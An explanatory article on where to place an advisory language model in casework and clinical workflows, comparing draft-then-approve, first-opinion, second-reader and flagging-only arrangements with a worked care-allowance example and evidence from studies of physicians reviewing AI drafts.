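# Where to place an advisory language model inside a decision workflow

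## Advisory models and the points where they can enter a decision

An advisory model is a language model whose output a person must consider, and may reject, before any decision takes effect. Given a case file and a set of rules, it can summarise the file, propose an outcome, write the letter announcing it, or check a letter that a member of staff has written. Organisations that bring such tools into casework usually promise that people will still make the decisions. US Veterans Affairs officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace their claims processors, as Robles (2026) reported in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. A member of Congress said that some staff had reported incorrect information from the department's claims technology. A promise that people will decide establishes who signs, but what the signer has read by then, and whether they formed their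 own view before seeing the model's output, depend on where the model is placed in the workflow.

### The steps of a decision

A decision on a file goes through five steps. Someone collects the evidence, forms a view, writes it up, checks the result and signs it. In a small office one person may do all five, but a model can take over one step without changing the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work similarly into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. Casework needs separate steps for writing up and checking because language models now do both.

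In an invented example, a caseworker decides applications for a care allowance. She works from a forty-page file that contains the application form, a letter from the family doctor, a nurse's report on a home visit, and some bank statements. The allowance goes to people who have needed daily help with washing or dressing for at least six months by the day they apply. One man applied on 1 September. His doctor writes that he has needed help since an operation in late May, but on page 31 the nurse notes that his daughter has dressed him every morning since January. The nurse is right, so the allowance is due. However, the office's model uses the doctor's date, calculates about three months, and produces a refusal.

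### One application under four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the caseworker has seen when the output appears | What she has not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-then-approve | Writes the decision, which she edits, approves or rejects | The finished draft | Any page of the file she has not chosen to open |
| First opinion | Shows a proposed outcome before she has recorded hers | The proposed outcome, perhaps with reasons | The file, or most of it |
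| Second reader | Shows a proposed outcome only after she has recorded hers | The file and her own recorded view | Any model output until that moment |
| Flagging-only | Checks her work in the background and shows a message only at a possible error | The file and her own work | Any model output at all, in most cases |

Under draft-then-approve, she opens the case and finds a complete refusal letter that gives the May date and cites the doctor as the source. The letter doesn't mention page 31. The model has done the first three steps, leaving her to check and sign the letter. To form her own view, she would have to repeat the first two steps, even though the office presumably bought the model to save her that work.

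As a first opinion, the same output appears at the top of her screen as "probably not eligible, need began in May." She still reads the file and writes the decision herself, but she has already seen an answer and may be inclined to explain away the nurse's remark about January. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, use "AI-first", a term from an earlier review, for any prediction that comes before the person's final decision. The term covers both drafts and first opinions, although they leave the person quite different amounts of work. The paper also lists help that the person asks for. An "ask the model" button can provide a first opinion in one case and a second reader in another, depending on when she presses it.

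With the model as second reader, she reads the file, finds January and records an award before she sees the model's advice to refuse. The disagreement gives her a reason to reopen page 31, and she may then keep her answer or talk herself out of it. If she had also missed the nurse's note, she and the model would have agreed on May, and the agreement would have felt like confirmation. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, credit this order of work with reducing automation bias but note that it adds reading time. Their category also includes systems that show the radiologist only discrepancies. Those are better classed separately as flagging-only, because a person who sees only some of the second opinions, rather than all of them, has to interpret what it means when the system shows nothing.

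When a model only flags problems, its silence is hard to interpret. Suppose the caseworker is tired and writes a refusal based on the doctor's letter, and the model has picked up the same wrong date. No message appears, and she cannot tell whether the check found her work sound or missed the same error she did. Flagging is useful when the model and the person make different mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) looks at researchers choosing studies for a literature review, where the models flagged studies that the human screeners had wrongly dropped.

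All four versions assume that the caseworker reads the file itself. An office may well have the model summarise it first, in which case the model enters at the first step, whatever the later arrangement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace themes through a family's case notes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the goals set for the family, especially in complex cases. A summary of the care-allowance file that leaves out page 31 undermines even the second-reader arrangement, because the caseworker still records her own view first but bases it on evidence that the model selected.

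### Advising and filtering

Whether a system is advisory depends on what happens to cases in practice, not on the product's name or a minister's assurances. For example, the UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and suggests which case officials should act on next. IPIC is not a language model, but the dispute over whether it is advisory is relevant to language models too. The Home Office told the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that the tool gives "recommendations only", that staff can accept or reject each one and have no targets for either, and that an acceptance has no effect until someone enters it in the casework system. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024). The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool,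 and its *Automating the hostile environment* describes a design in which officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. These accounts can both be true, since officials may be free to reject a recommendation even though rejecting it takes more work. Data on how often officials reject recommendations, and how long they look at a case before doing so, would be better evidence of whether the tool is advisory than either account.

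Design documents are also a poor guide to where a model enters a decision. Woolley and colleagues had two people and six language models classify 15 clinical trials from their registry entries, and the order in which human and AI contributed in those trials was hard to determine. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reviews its field and finds that researchers mostly use language models to assign labels and screen material, and seldom to support their own decisions, although they describe the models as collaborators. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) looked at automations on n8n, a platform where users chain software steps together, and found that most designs connect model output to an action with no explicit human step.

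The clearest departure from advice is the filter. Suppose the care-allowance office, short of staff, has the model refuse every application that fails the six-month rule and pass the rest to the caseworker. She reads each file in her tray with great care. The man whose daughter dresses him is not in the tray. A model that filters out cases nobody then reads has decided those cases, and no amount of diligence over the remainder reaches the mistakes among them. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe the general problem: an early automated stage can foreclose outcomes before the human stage begins, and a process with adequate human input overall can still leave some people with none. (Whether the law then treats the decision as automated is a separate question.)

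Filters can also work in the applicant's favour. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes how Norway's immigration directorate automates positive decisions on family-immigration and citizenship applications and leaves the others to caseworkers, so a person makes every refusal but nobody reviews the automated grants for mistakes. In literature screening, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) mentions systems that accept a decision wherever several models agree and send people only the disputed records. This filter doesn't catch errors that the models share. Kocak and Cuocolo describe a radiology version in which software finalises the normal scans and the radiologist audits a sample of them. The audit can show how often the filter fails, but no radiologist reads the scans outside the sample.

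Some tools sort cases without filtering any out. From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office graded visa applicants by risk, with nationality as a factor, and officers gave higher-risk applicants more scrutiny. Palmiotto quotes the department's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". An officer did decide each case, but applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for a decision. The department withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it.

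Reordering a queue is a milder intervention still, provided reviewers eventually reach every case. In one simulation that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, AI ordering cut the average time to report a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, though the longest waits could grow. If reviewers never reach the end of the queue, the ordering filters out the cases left there. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Even if staff decide every claim the model selects, they won't review a claim it passes over unless that claim reaches them by another route.

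### The terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias means accepting automated output without the scrutiny that the other available evidence calls for. A caseworker shows it if she signs a model's draft refusal when a nurse's report in the file contradicts the draft. If the report never reached the file, her decision is still wrong, but it isn't automation bias because she had no evidence against the draft. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, require that such evidence be available. They distinguish a weak form, in which the caseworker never reads the report, from a strong form, in which she reads it and follows the model anyway. On their account, a case may not count as automation bias if the workload is unreasonable, so when a caseworker has ninety seconds per file, the fault may lie with her employer. Some studies also find no special deference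 to algorithms. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, report three Dutch experiments in which participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert.

When she signs the wrong refusal, she makes a commission error, a mistake that comes from following wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, the bank statements in the file might belong to another man of the same name, but the background check shows no message and she does not look. Kazim and Tomlinson link omission errors to systems that alert and commission errors to systems that recommend. This division links flagging-only to omission errors and the other three arrangements to commission errors. A draft can lead to both, because she may accept a wrong date in the letter and also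 miss that it ignores the applicant's request for back payment. The aid itself can cause omission errors. In a simulated flight task that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

Anchoring happens when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgements towards it, and it can affect even someone who rejects that answer. Suppose the model proposes twelve hours of care a week. The caseworker thinks this is too low and awards fourteen, but she would have awarded twenty if she had seen only the file.

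Rubber-stamping is approving output without examining the case. A reviewer who signs thirty drafts before lunch without opening any files is rubber-stamping, even if most of the drafts are correct. The lack of review is harder to notice when the drafts are consistently good.

Two rates measure a reviewer's work. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects or rejects, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes or rejects. Both are needed, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Suppose she reviews 200 drafts in a month, of which 20 are wrong. She catches 12 of the 20 wrong drafts (60%) and wrongly overrides 9 of the 180 right ones (5%). If every catch leads to a right decision, the office issues 8 + 9 = 17 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without review. If the model improves until only 4 drafts in 200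 are wrong and her rates stay the same, she catches two or three and wrongly overrides about ten. The office then issues about eleven wrong decisions, compared with four without review. In general, review reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-override rate.

### What is particular to language models

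Most of this vocabulary comes from cockpits and control rooms, where the aid gave an alarm, a reading or a short instruction. Someone given a risk score of 0.3 still has to write a decision with reasons for the applicant, and may notice while writing that the reasons do not hold. A language model supplies both the answer and the reasons, in a letter ready to sign. Approving the letter takes a click, while rejecting it means writing another. This is the same imbalance in effort that Privacy International found in the Home Office tool, and it arises here without anyone having designed it in.

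The prose also misleads, because readers take ease of reading as a cue to truth, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) recounts. This was a somewhat reliable cue when polished writing took education and editing, but generative AI lets anyone produce it with almost no effort. In the care-allowance office, a trainee who was unsure of the six-month rule would probably have written a hesitant letter, and the caseworker would have noticed the hesitation and checked the file. The model's refusal reads equally well whether the date is right or wrong. Looking hard for such errors is tiring. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) put several models through three rounds of evaluation and found that verification placed a substantial burden on the evaluators and probably made their judgement drift.

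*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) measured one error of this type. When pressed to cover a topic fully, two commercial models drafting scientific text invented up to 25% of their citations and never marked where evidence was missing. When the instructions tied each claim to approved evidence, the same models invented no citations and left visible placeholders in the gaps. The test covered citations in scientific writing, not benefits decisions, but it suggests that whoever sets up a model has some control over whether its drafts show what is missing. It would be harder to sign a refusal letter without reading it if the letter had a bracket where the starting date should be and a note that the doctor and the nurse disagree.

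## The model drafts and a person approves

More than 100 health systems now let language models draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Most of the evidence on having a person approve a model's drafts comes from these messages, because the records software logs when a clinician opens a message, whether they start from the draft, and when they send the reply.

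### From the incoming message to the sent reply

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how a large Dutch hospital produced and used these drafts. When a message arrived, one model sorted it as a general question or as one about results, medication or paperwork. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4, then drafted a reply using the message, instructions for that category, and selected items from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, current medication and future appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send a draft straight to the patient.

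The clinicians had no access to the model's instructions. The hospital used the same ones for all 14 specialties and, to comply with European rules on medical devices, told the model to give no medical advice. A clinician who didn't know this might take the lack of advice in a draft to mean that the patient needed none. A draft also won't reflect anything in the patient's record that nobody selected for the model to read, but it will look just as complete.

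When a clinician sends the reply, the draft becomes the clinician's own statement. At UC San Diego Health, the software added a default line to replies: "Part of the message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample draft that already has this line, with a name filled in, so the line proves only that someone sent the message. In other workplaces, approval can stop a benefit, put an order on a court's docket or run a coding agent's command, and some of these actions are much harder to undo than sending a message.

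### Checking what a draft leaves out

Someone who writes a reply starts by asking what matters in the case, while someone who checks a draft starts from the text and asks whether each sentence is right. Checking this way catches wrong statements reasonably well, but it can miss omissions. In the care-allowance example, the caseworker can look for the May date in the file, but the refusal letter gives her no reason to turn to page 31. To find what the draft has left out, she has to read the whole file to learn what a complete letter would contain.

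Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who wrote about constant nausea. The drafted reply was that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously false, so a reviewer checking it line by line might have found nothing to correct.

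Omissions of this type follow a pattern in which the model tends to answer when a clinician would first ask a question. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Three small models without special instructions asked about these in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. Some of the clinicians were paid experts who followed a guide that covered such questions, which probably raises their figures. Training the models to prefer replies with the missing elements raised the shares of drafts that asked about symptoms and medication to 29% and 20%, so a hospital can reduce the problem before any reviewer sees a draft.

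### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington to each review and edit 18 drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

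At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the four wrong drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the message, 35–45% of the physicians (seven to nine) sent the wrong draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error and at most nine made no edits, at least four physicians per message edited the draft but left the error in it.

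In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that got these answers about safety from its doctors after a pilot would presumably have adopted the model.

The physicians often missed visible errors as well as omissions. Five of the 20 noticed the problem with the child's message, and no more than seven corrected the drug's name, although the wrong name was on the page. A wrong statement gives a reviewer something to check, but she may not check it.

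The study was small, and the patients were fictitious, so nobody would have come to harm. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the results cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply. The error rate of 22% of drafts may also be higher than a hospital would see in practice. For comparison, in one of the 23 studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), about 7% of the drafts written for hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

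### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In daily work clinicians can ignore a draft, and in the American hospitals they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten months of software logs for 75 staff at a large New York health system. When staff saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. Hu and colleagues list early pilots with rates between 12% and 20%.

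This is somewhat reassuring after Biro's results, because a physician who writes her own reply cannot approve a wrong draft. But clinicians presumably use the drafts that look right to them, and the wrong drafts in Biro's study looked right to most of the physicians.

Unused drafts still take up time. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Staff who started from a draft responded in a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those who wrote from scratch. But the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the gain, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

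Tai-Seale and colleagues ran a study in San Diego that was closer to a trial. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or after three weeks, and also followed 70 of the volunteers' colleagues who didn't take part. They designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time spent on messages, but reading time rose by 21.8%, writing time did not change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer.

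Longer reading could be good news if it means that physicians were checking the drafts. But in the group that started first, the median reading time rose only from 26 to 31 seconds, and two of the sample drafts in the paper run to more than a hundred words. Five extra seconds is not long to check that much text against a patient's record. (Some checking may have happened after the physician opened the reply, when the software was already counting the time as writing.)

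In the Dutch data, clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording spent less time writing the reply than those who chose a blank reply (a median of 74 seconds versus 88), but more time before they started it (53 seconds versus 34). The whole task took about the same time, with medians of 153 and 157 seconds. The slowest group, at 171 seconds, opened the draft and then replaced nearly all of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that clinicians used the draft for 58% of replies, but this counts every reply for which they opened one. Only 227 of the 919 replies, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the draft.

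Clinicians may value drafts even when they save no time. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, reading and writing times stayed the same while scores for workload and exhaustion fell. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies. It reports low use in live pilots, a nearly universal need for edits, and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so clinicians may well use drafts from newer models more often.

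The Dartmouth study draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. Seegmiller and colleagues used 144,000 of them to train models and drew their test cases from the other 2,000. A judge model compared each AI-drafted reply with one that a clinician had written, and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add and delete. Nobody timed any editing, and the hospital did not use the models on live messages, although Dartmouth's press release describes a portal that drafts replies with AI.

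On this measure, the best models would have reduced editing by 25–26%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. He adds that editing 75% could take longer than starting from scratch. The two measures aren't identical, but even the best drafts seem closer to his 75% figure.

### Where the saving comes from

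In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye doctors in India under controlled conditions as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in its draft.

| Way of working | Average time per answer | Drafts the doctors changed | Average time when they changed something | Harmful ratings |
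|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 s | – | – | 14 |
| Editing the draft | 28 s | 23.6% | 50 s | 7 |
| Instructing the model | 46 s | 35.4% | 85 s | 5 |

On average, reviewing a draft took the doctors about half as long as writing an answer from scratch. But when they changed anything in a draft, they needed 50 seconds, about the same as for writing, so the saving came entirely from the drafts they left unchanged. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of those, for a paragraph of some 350 characters. That is enough time to read the paragraph and think about it briefly, which may be all the doctors needed for routine questions in their own specialty.

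Even so, other doctors in the study, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. Length may explain part of this, since the doctors' own answers averaged 90 characters and the edited drafts 335. Still, the result is evidence that when the questions are routine and the model is competent, a lightly checked draft can be better than what a busy expert would have typed.

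The doctors also left in statements they disagreed with. One draft told patients they could wash their hair a week after surgery. The doctor who reviewed it tells his own patients to wait two weeks, but he kept the sentence because it was "not completely wrong". Others admitted skipping small corrections when an answer seemed good enough.

### Why counting edits tells little

Software records every change to a draft, but the number of edits is unreliable proof that someone scrutinised it. In the hair-washing example, the doctor read the advice and disagreed with it but did not edit it. In Biro's study, some physicians edited a draft but left a dangerous error in it.

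Most edits also have little to do with errors. Across the two conditions with drafts, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail, 43 additions, 9 changes of wording, and 27 corrections of something wrong or ambiguous. Almost all the doctors removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor", which a reviewer can do without opening the patient's record.

Heavy editing may reflect taste. Seegmiller and colleagues had several clinicians answer the same messages, then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. They estimated that this would have reduced editing by only 24%, slightly less than drafts from the best models did. Competent clinicians would rewrite most of each other's replies, so a heavily edited draft isn't necessarily bad. If managers set a minimum number of edits, staff could meet it with trivial changes, such as rewording the greeting.

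A similar problem arises when people correct labels that a model has suggested, such as whether a comment is abusive. If annotators change only the labels they find clearly wrong, borderline comments will keep the model's label, even where most people would have chosen a different one unaided. If researchers then use the approved labels as an answer key, the model will score better than it should, and the low number of corrections will look like further proof of its accuracy.

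### Court orders that skipped review

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after the parties pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law clerk in Mississippi had used the AI search tool Perplexity on an order for Judge Henry Wingate. In New Jersey, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research that went into a draft decision by Judge Julien Neals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors: misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

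Both judges said that the rulings had gone out without their chambers' usual review, TribLive reports, and Neals wrote that his draft "was released in error — human error". On that account, no review took place, so the cases are weak evidence about how well judges check drafts. They better support the conclusion that a review step needs something to enforce it, like the Dutch hospital's block on sending a draft directly.

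Even an enforced step may not be enough if the reviewer doesn't know where a draft came from. Neals said the intern had used ChatGPT without authorisation or disclosure. A judge who thinks a trainee wrote a draft will probably look for a trainee's mistakes, such as a misread precedent, rather than for invented people.

The errors were also the kind a reader can check, and the parties found them because they knew the case and had lawyers to read the order. A man who is refused a care allowance is in a weaker position. He knows when his daughter began to dress him, but he may not know that a nurse wrote it down.

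Wingate's order of July 2025 had paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, and the dispute continued after the correction. On 22 October 2026, an appeals court set aside an injunction he had granted against the law and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

### Changing the draft

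An office that keeps draft-then-approve can have the draft link every claim to its source in the file. In the care-allowance letter, "need began in May" would link to the relevant line of the doctor's letter. This would make checking much faster and expose an invented date at once. In this case, though, the doctor did write May, so the caseworker would find the claim confirmed and might sign the wrong refusal with more confidence than before. A list of the pages the draft had not used would help more with omissions. It would include page 31, but in a long file the list might be too long for anyone to read.

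Another option is to leave the outcome blank. The model sets out the facts and the six-month rule, and the caseworker fills in whether the man qualifies. She can no longer approve the letter with a click. Because she has to apply the rule herself, she may notice if the model has miscounted the months. But if May is the only date in the draft, she would still count from May. A blank outcome helps protect against bad reasoning from the facts, but not against a bad selection of them. To address the selection problem, the draft would also need gaps in the facts, like the placeholders that Jha and colleagues obtained when they tied each claim to approved evidence.

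Having the model write two competing drafts, one for an award and one for a refusal, deals with omissions more directly. To draft the award, the model has to look for evidence that the man needed help before March, and that search leads to the nurse's report. The caseworker then has two letters with different dates, so the missing fact shows up as a disagreement between them. She also has twice as much to read. In a clear case, one of the letters will be a persuasive argument for the wrong result, which could raise the false-override rate. And if both letters rest on a summary that left out page 31, both will contain the same mistake.

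Sharma and colleagues tested a different change, in which doctors told the model what to alter instead of editing the draft themselves. The doctors found this the least demanding way to work, and their colleagues rated the resulting answers as less harmful than directly edited ones. But corrections took longer, and the model did not always make the right ones. In one case, a doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it deleted the second. The reviewer therefore has to check the text again after each instruction. Doctors said highlighted changes helped them catch such mistakes.

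Seegmiller and colleagues suggest giving clinicians short prompts about what to cover, instead of finished text, at least where clinicians differ in what they would write. For the woman with nausea, a prompt might be "ask about other possible causes". In the care-allowance office, it might be "check when daily help began, in every report". The caseworker would have to open the file to act on it, and she would write the letter herself.

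## The model as first opinion or as second reader

Even if the caseworker writes every decision herself, the office still has to choose whether the model gives a first opinion or acts as a second reader.

The argument for committing first is based on anchoring. A caseworker who has already written "need began in January, page 31" can compare that finding with the model's refusal. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on when teams doing creative work should get access to AI, describes earlier research in which the timing of advice changed how much of it people used.

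Having caseworkers answer before they see the model's answer also leaves a record of their initial judgment. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted something about a person from a profile, saw an AI's prediction, and then answered again. Comparing the two answers shows how much they relied on the AI. An office that stores both answers can count how often caseworkers change their minds and, when the correct answer is later known, check whether they were right to. If the model goes first, the caseworker gives only one answer, so the office can't tell whether they agreed with the model or gave in to it.

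On the other hand, a caseworker who sees the model's view first reads the file once, knowing what to look for, and doesn't have to reopen a case she has just closed. If the model is usually better than she is, being pulled towards its answer will also make her more accurate on average, which an office that cares mainly about accuracy might welcome.

### Seventy physicians and a customised GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a language model. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training, and gave each up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point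 scale without knowing where each came from.

In one group, 27 physicians pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case and their answers and chose whether to revise them. In both groups, the model could also compare its analysis with the physician's, criticise each diagnosis and discuss the case.

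The average score was 85% with the model first and 82% with the model second. The second group's initial answers, made without AI, averaged 75% and served as the baseline. Both orders therefore helped, but the three-point gap between them could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point gap.

The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The 87% is better for comparison with the physicians' averages, since the 90% appears to be a rounded median (89.5%). By either figure, the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

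Seeing the model's opinion first had a clearer advantage on "clinically actionable decisions", the paper's term for the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The test behind this figure treated every case as independent, but each physician contributed about four, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The scores for evidence for and against each diagnosis did not differ.

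Cases took 631 seconds on average with the model first and 688 with it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the second group had not followed the instructions in every case. Without them, that group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half matters on a ten-minute case, although some offices would gladly accept it for an independent view.

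Advice also did some harm. In the second-reader group, the actionable score rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician saw the model's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). The model may have misled just as many physicians in the other group, but the trial could not have detected this because those physicians had no earlier answer to compare with.

An office that wants its staff to catch the model's mistakes can't choose between the two orders from the averages alone. When the model scores 87% and the unaided physician 75%, any arrangement that brings the physician closer to the model will tend to raise her score, even if she has stopped thinking for herself. The office would need to know how physicians did on the cases the model got wrong, which Everett and colleagues do not report separately.

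### What experts do after committing

An older experiment does separate them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Their AI was a set of image-recognition networks, not a language model, and it marked suspected findings with a red triangle and a confidence score. Eleven radiologists saw these marks from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

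Once they had committed, the eight barely moved. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They were resisting good and bad advice alike, as the results show for the findings on which experts usually agree and the answer key is most reliable:

| | AI shown first | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist correct when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 62% | 66% |
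| Radiologist wrong when the AI was right (false-override rate) | 4% | 6% |

Committing first raised the catch rate by four points and the false-override rate by two. On these figures, showing the AI first produces fewer errors overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, because the two points gained on its right answers then outweigh the four lost on its wrong ones. Across all findings, the AI was right 94% of the time, and the radiologists who saw its answer first were slightly more accurate (91% versus 90%). All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. The calculation also counts every error equally, which may not suit a benefits office if a wrong refusal leaves someone without care.

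Radiologists who committed to their own findings before seeing the AI's marks took no measurably longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. The order also made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists confirmed 67% of the AI's marks on these when they saw the marks first and 65% when they committed first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists look hard at anything that could kill the dog and rely more on the AI for the rest.

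Human radiologists behaved similarly in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* Eight of them diagnosed prostate cancer from 75 MRI scans, then saw the prediction of an image-recognition AI that was more accurate than they were. They switched in only 20.4% of disagreements, and the second look added about 21 seconds to a two-minute task. In a later session they saw the AI's prediction first. They followed it slightly more often, but on the 50 scans common to both sessions their accuracy hardly changed. (Before the second session, the radiologists had also received statistics on their own performance and the AI's, so the comparison does not isolate the order.)

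The physicians in Everett's trial changed their answers much more readily. Fourteen of the 43 who committed first never asked the model anything beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed something in their answers. The instructions made them choose between revising and keeping each response, which may have encouraged changes. GPT-4 also gave reasons and criticised the physicians' own reasoning, whereas a red triangle comes with no explanation. If the reasons made the difference, recording a first answer protects less against a language model than against the image software in the older studies.

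### When the AI gets worse

Systems can also fail after people have learned to trust them. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

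One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they classified 52% of the sounds correctly, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Every correct answer in that block contradicted the AI, so by this measure the physicians who committed first caught fewer of its errors.

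A 13-point gap in one block, among 48 people, is weak evidence that committing first does harm, but it does not support the idea that committing first protects. One possible explanation is that physicians' first answers in that block were little better than guesses, and not worth defending, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and the visual display. Neely also notes that the task tested a single skill, that 38% of the participants were in training, and that the failure was far more abrupt than most real ones.

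Earlier experiments with lay participants are mixed as well. Of three that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found marginal gains from committing first, one found less reliance on wrong advice, and one, on algorithmic risk assessments, found no difference in performance. Among the four studies with experts, none shows a clear gain in accuracy:

| Study | Task | AI alone | AI first | Own view first |
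|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Written medical cases | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | X-rays of dogs | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | Prostate MRI, 50 shared scans | 70% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Trial summarised by Neely | Heart sounds, last block | 0% | 65% | 52% |

All four studies ask the person who committed to an answer to reconsider it. She is badly placed to do that, since she sometimes defends a wrong answer because it is hers or abandons a right one because the model argues well. Her independent first answer may be more useful to someone else, who can compare it with the model's.

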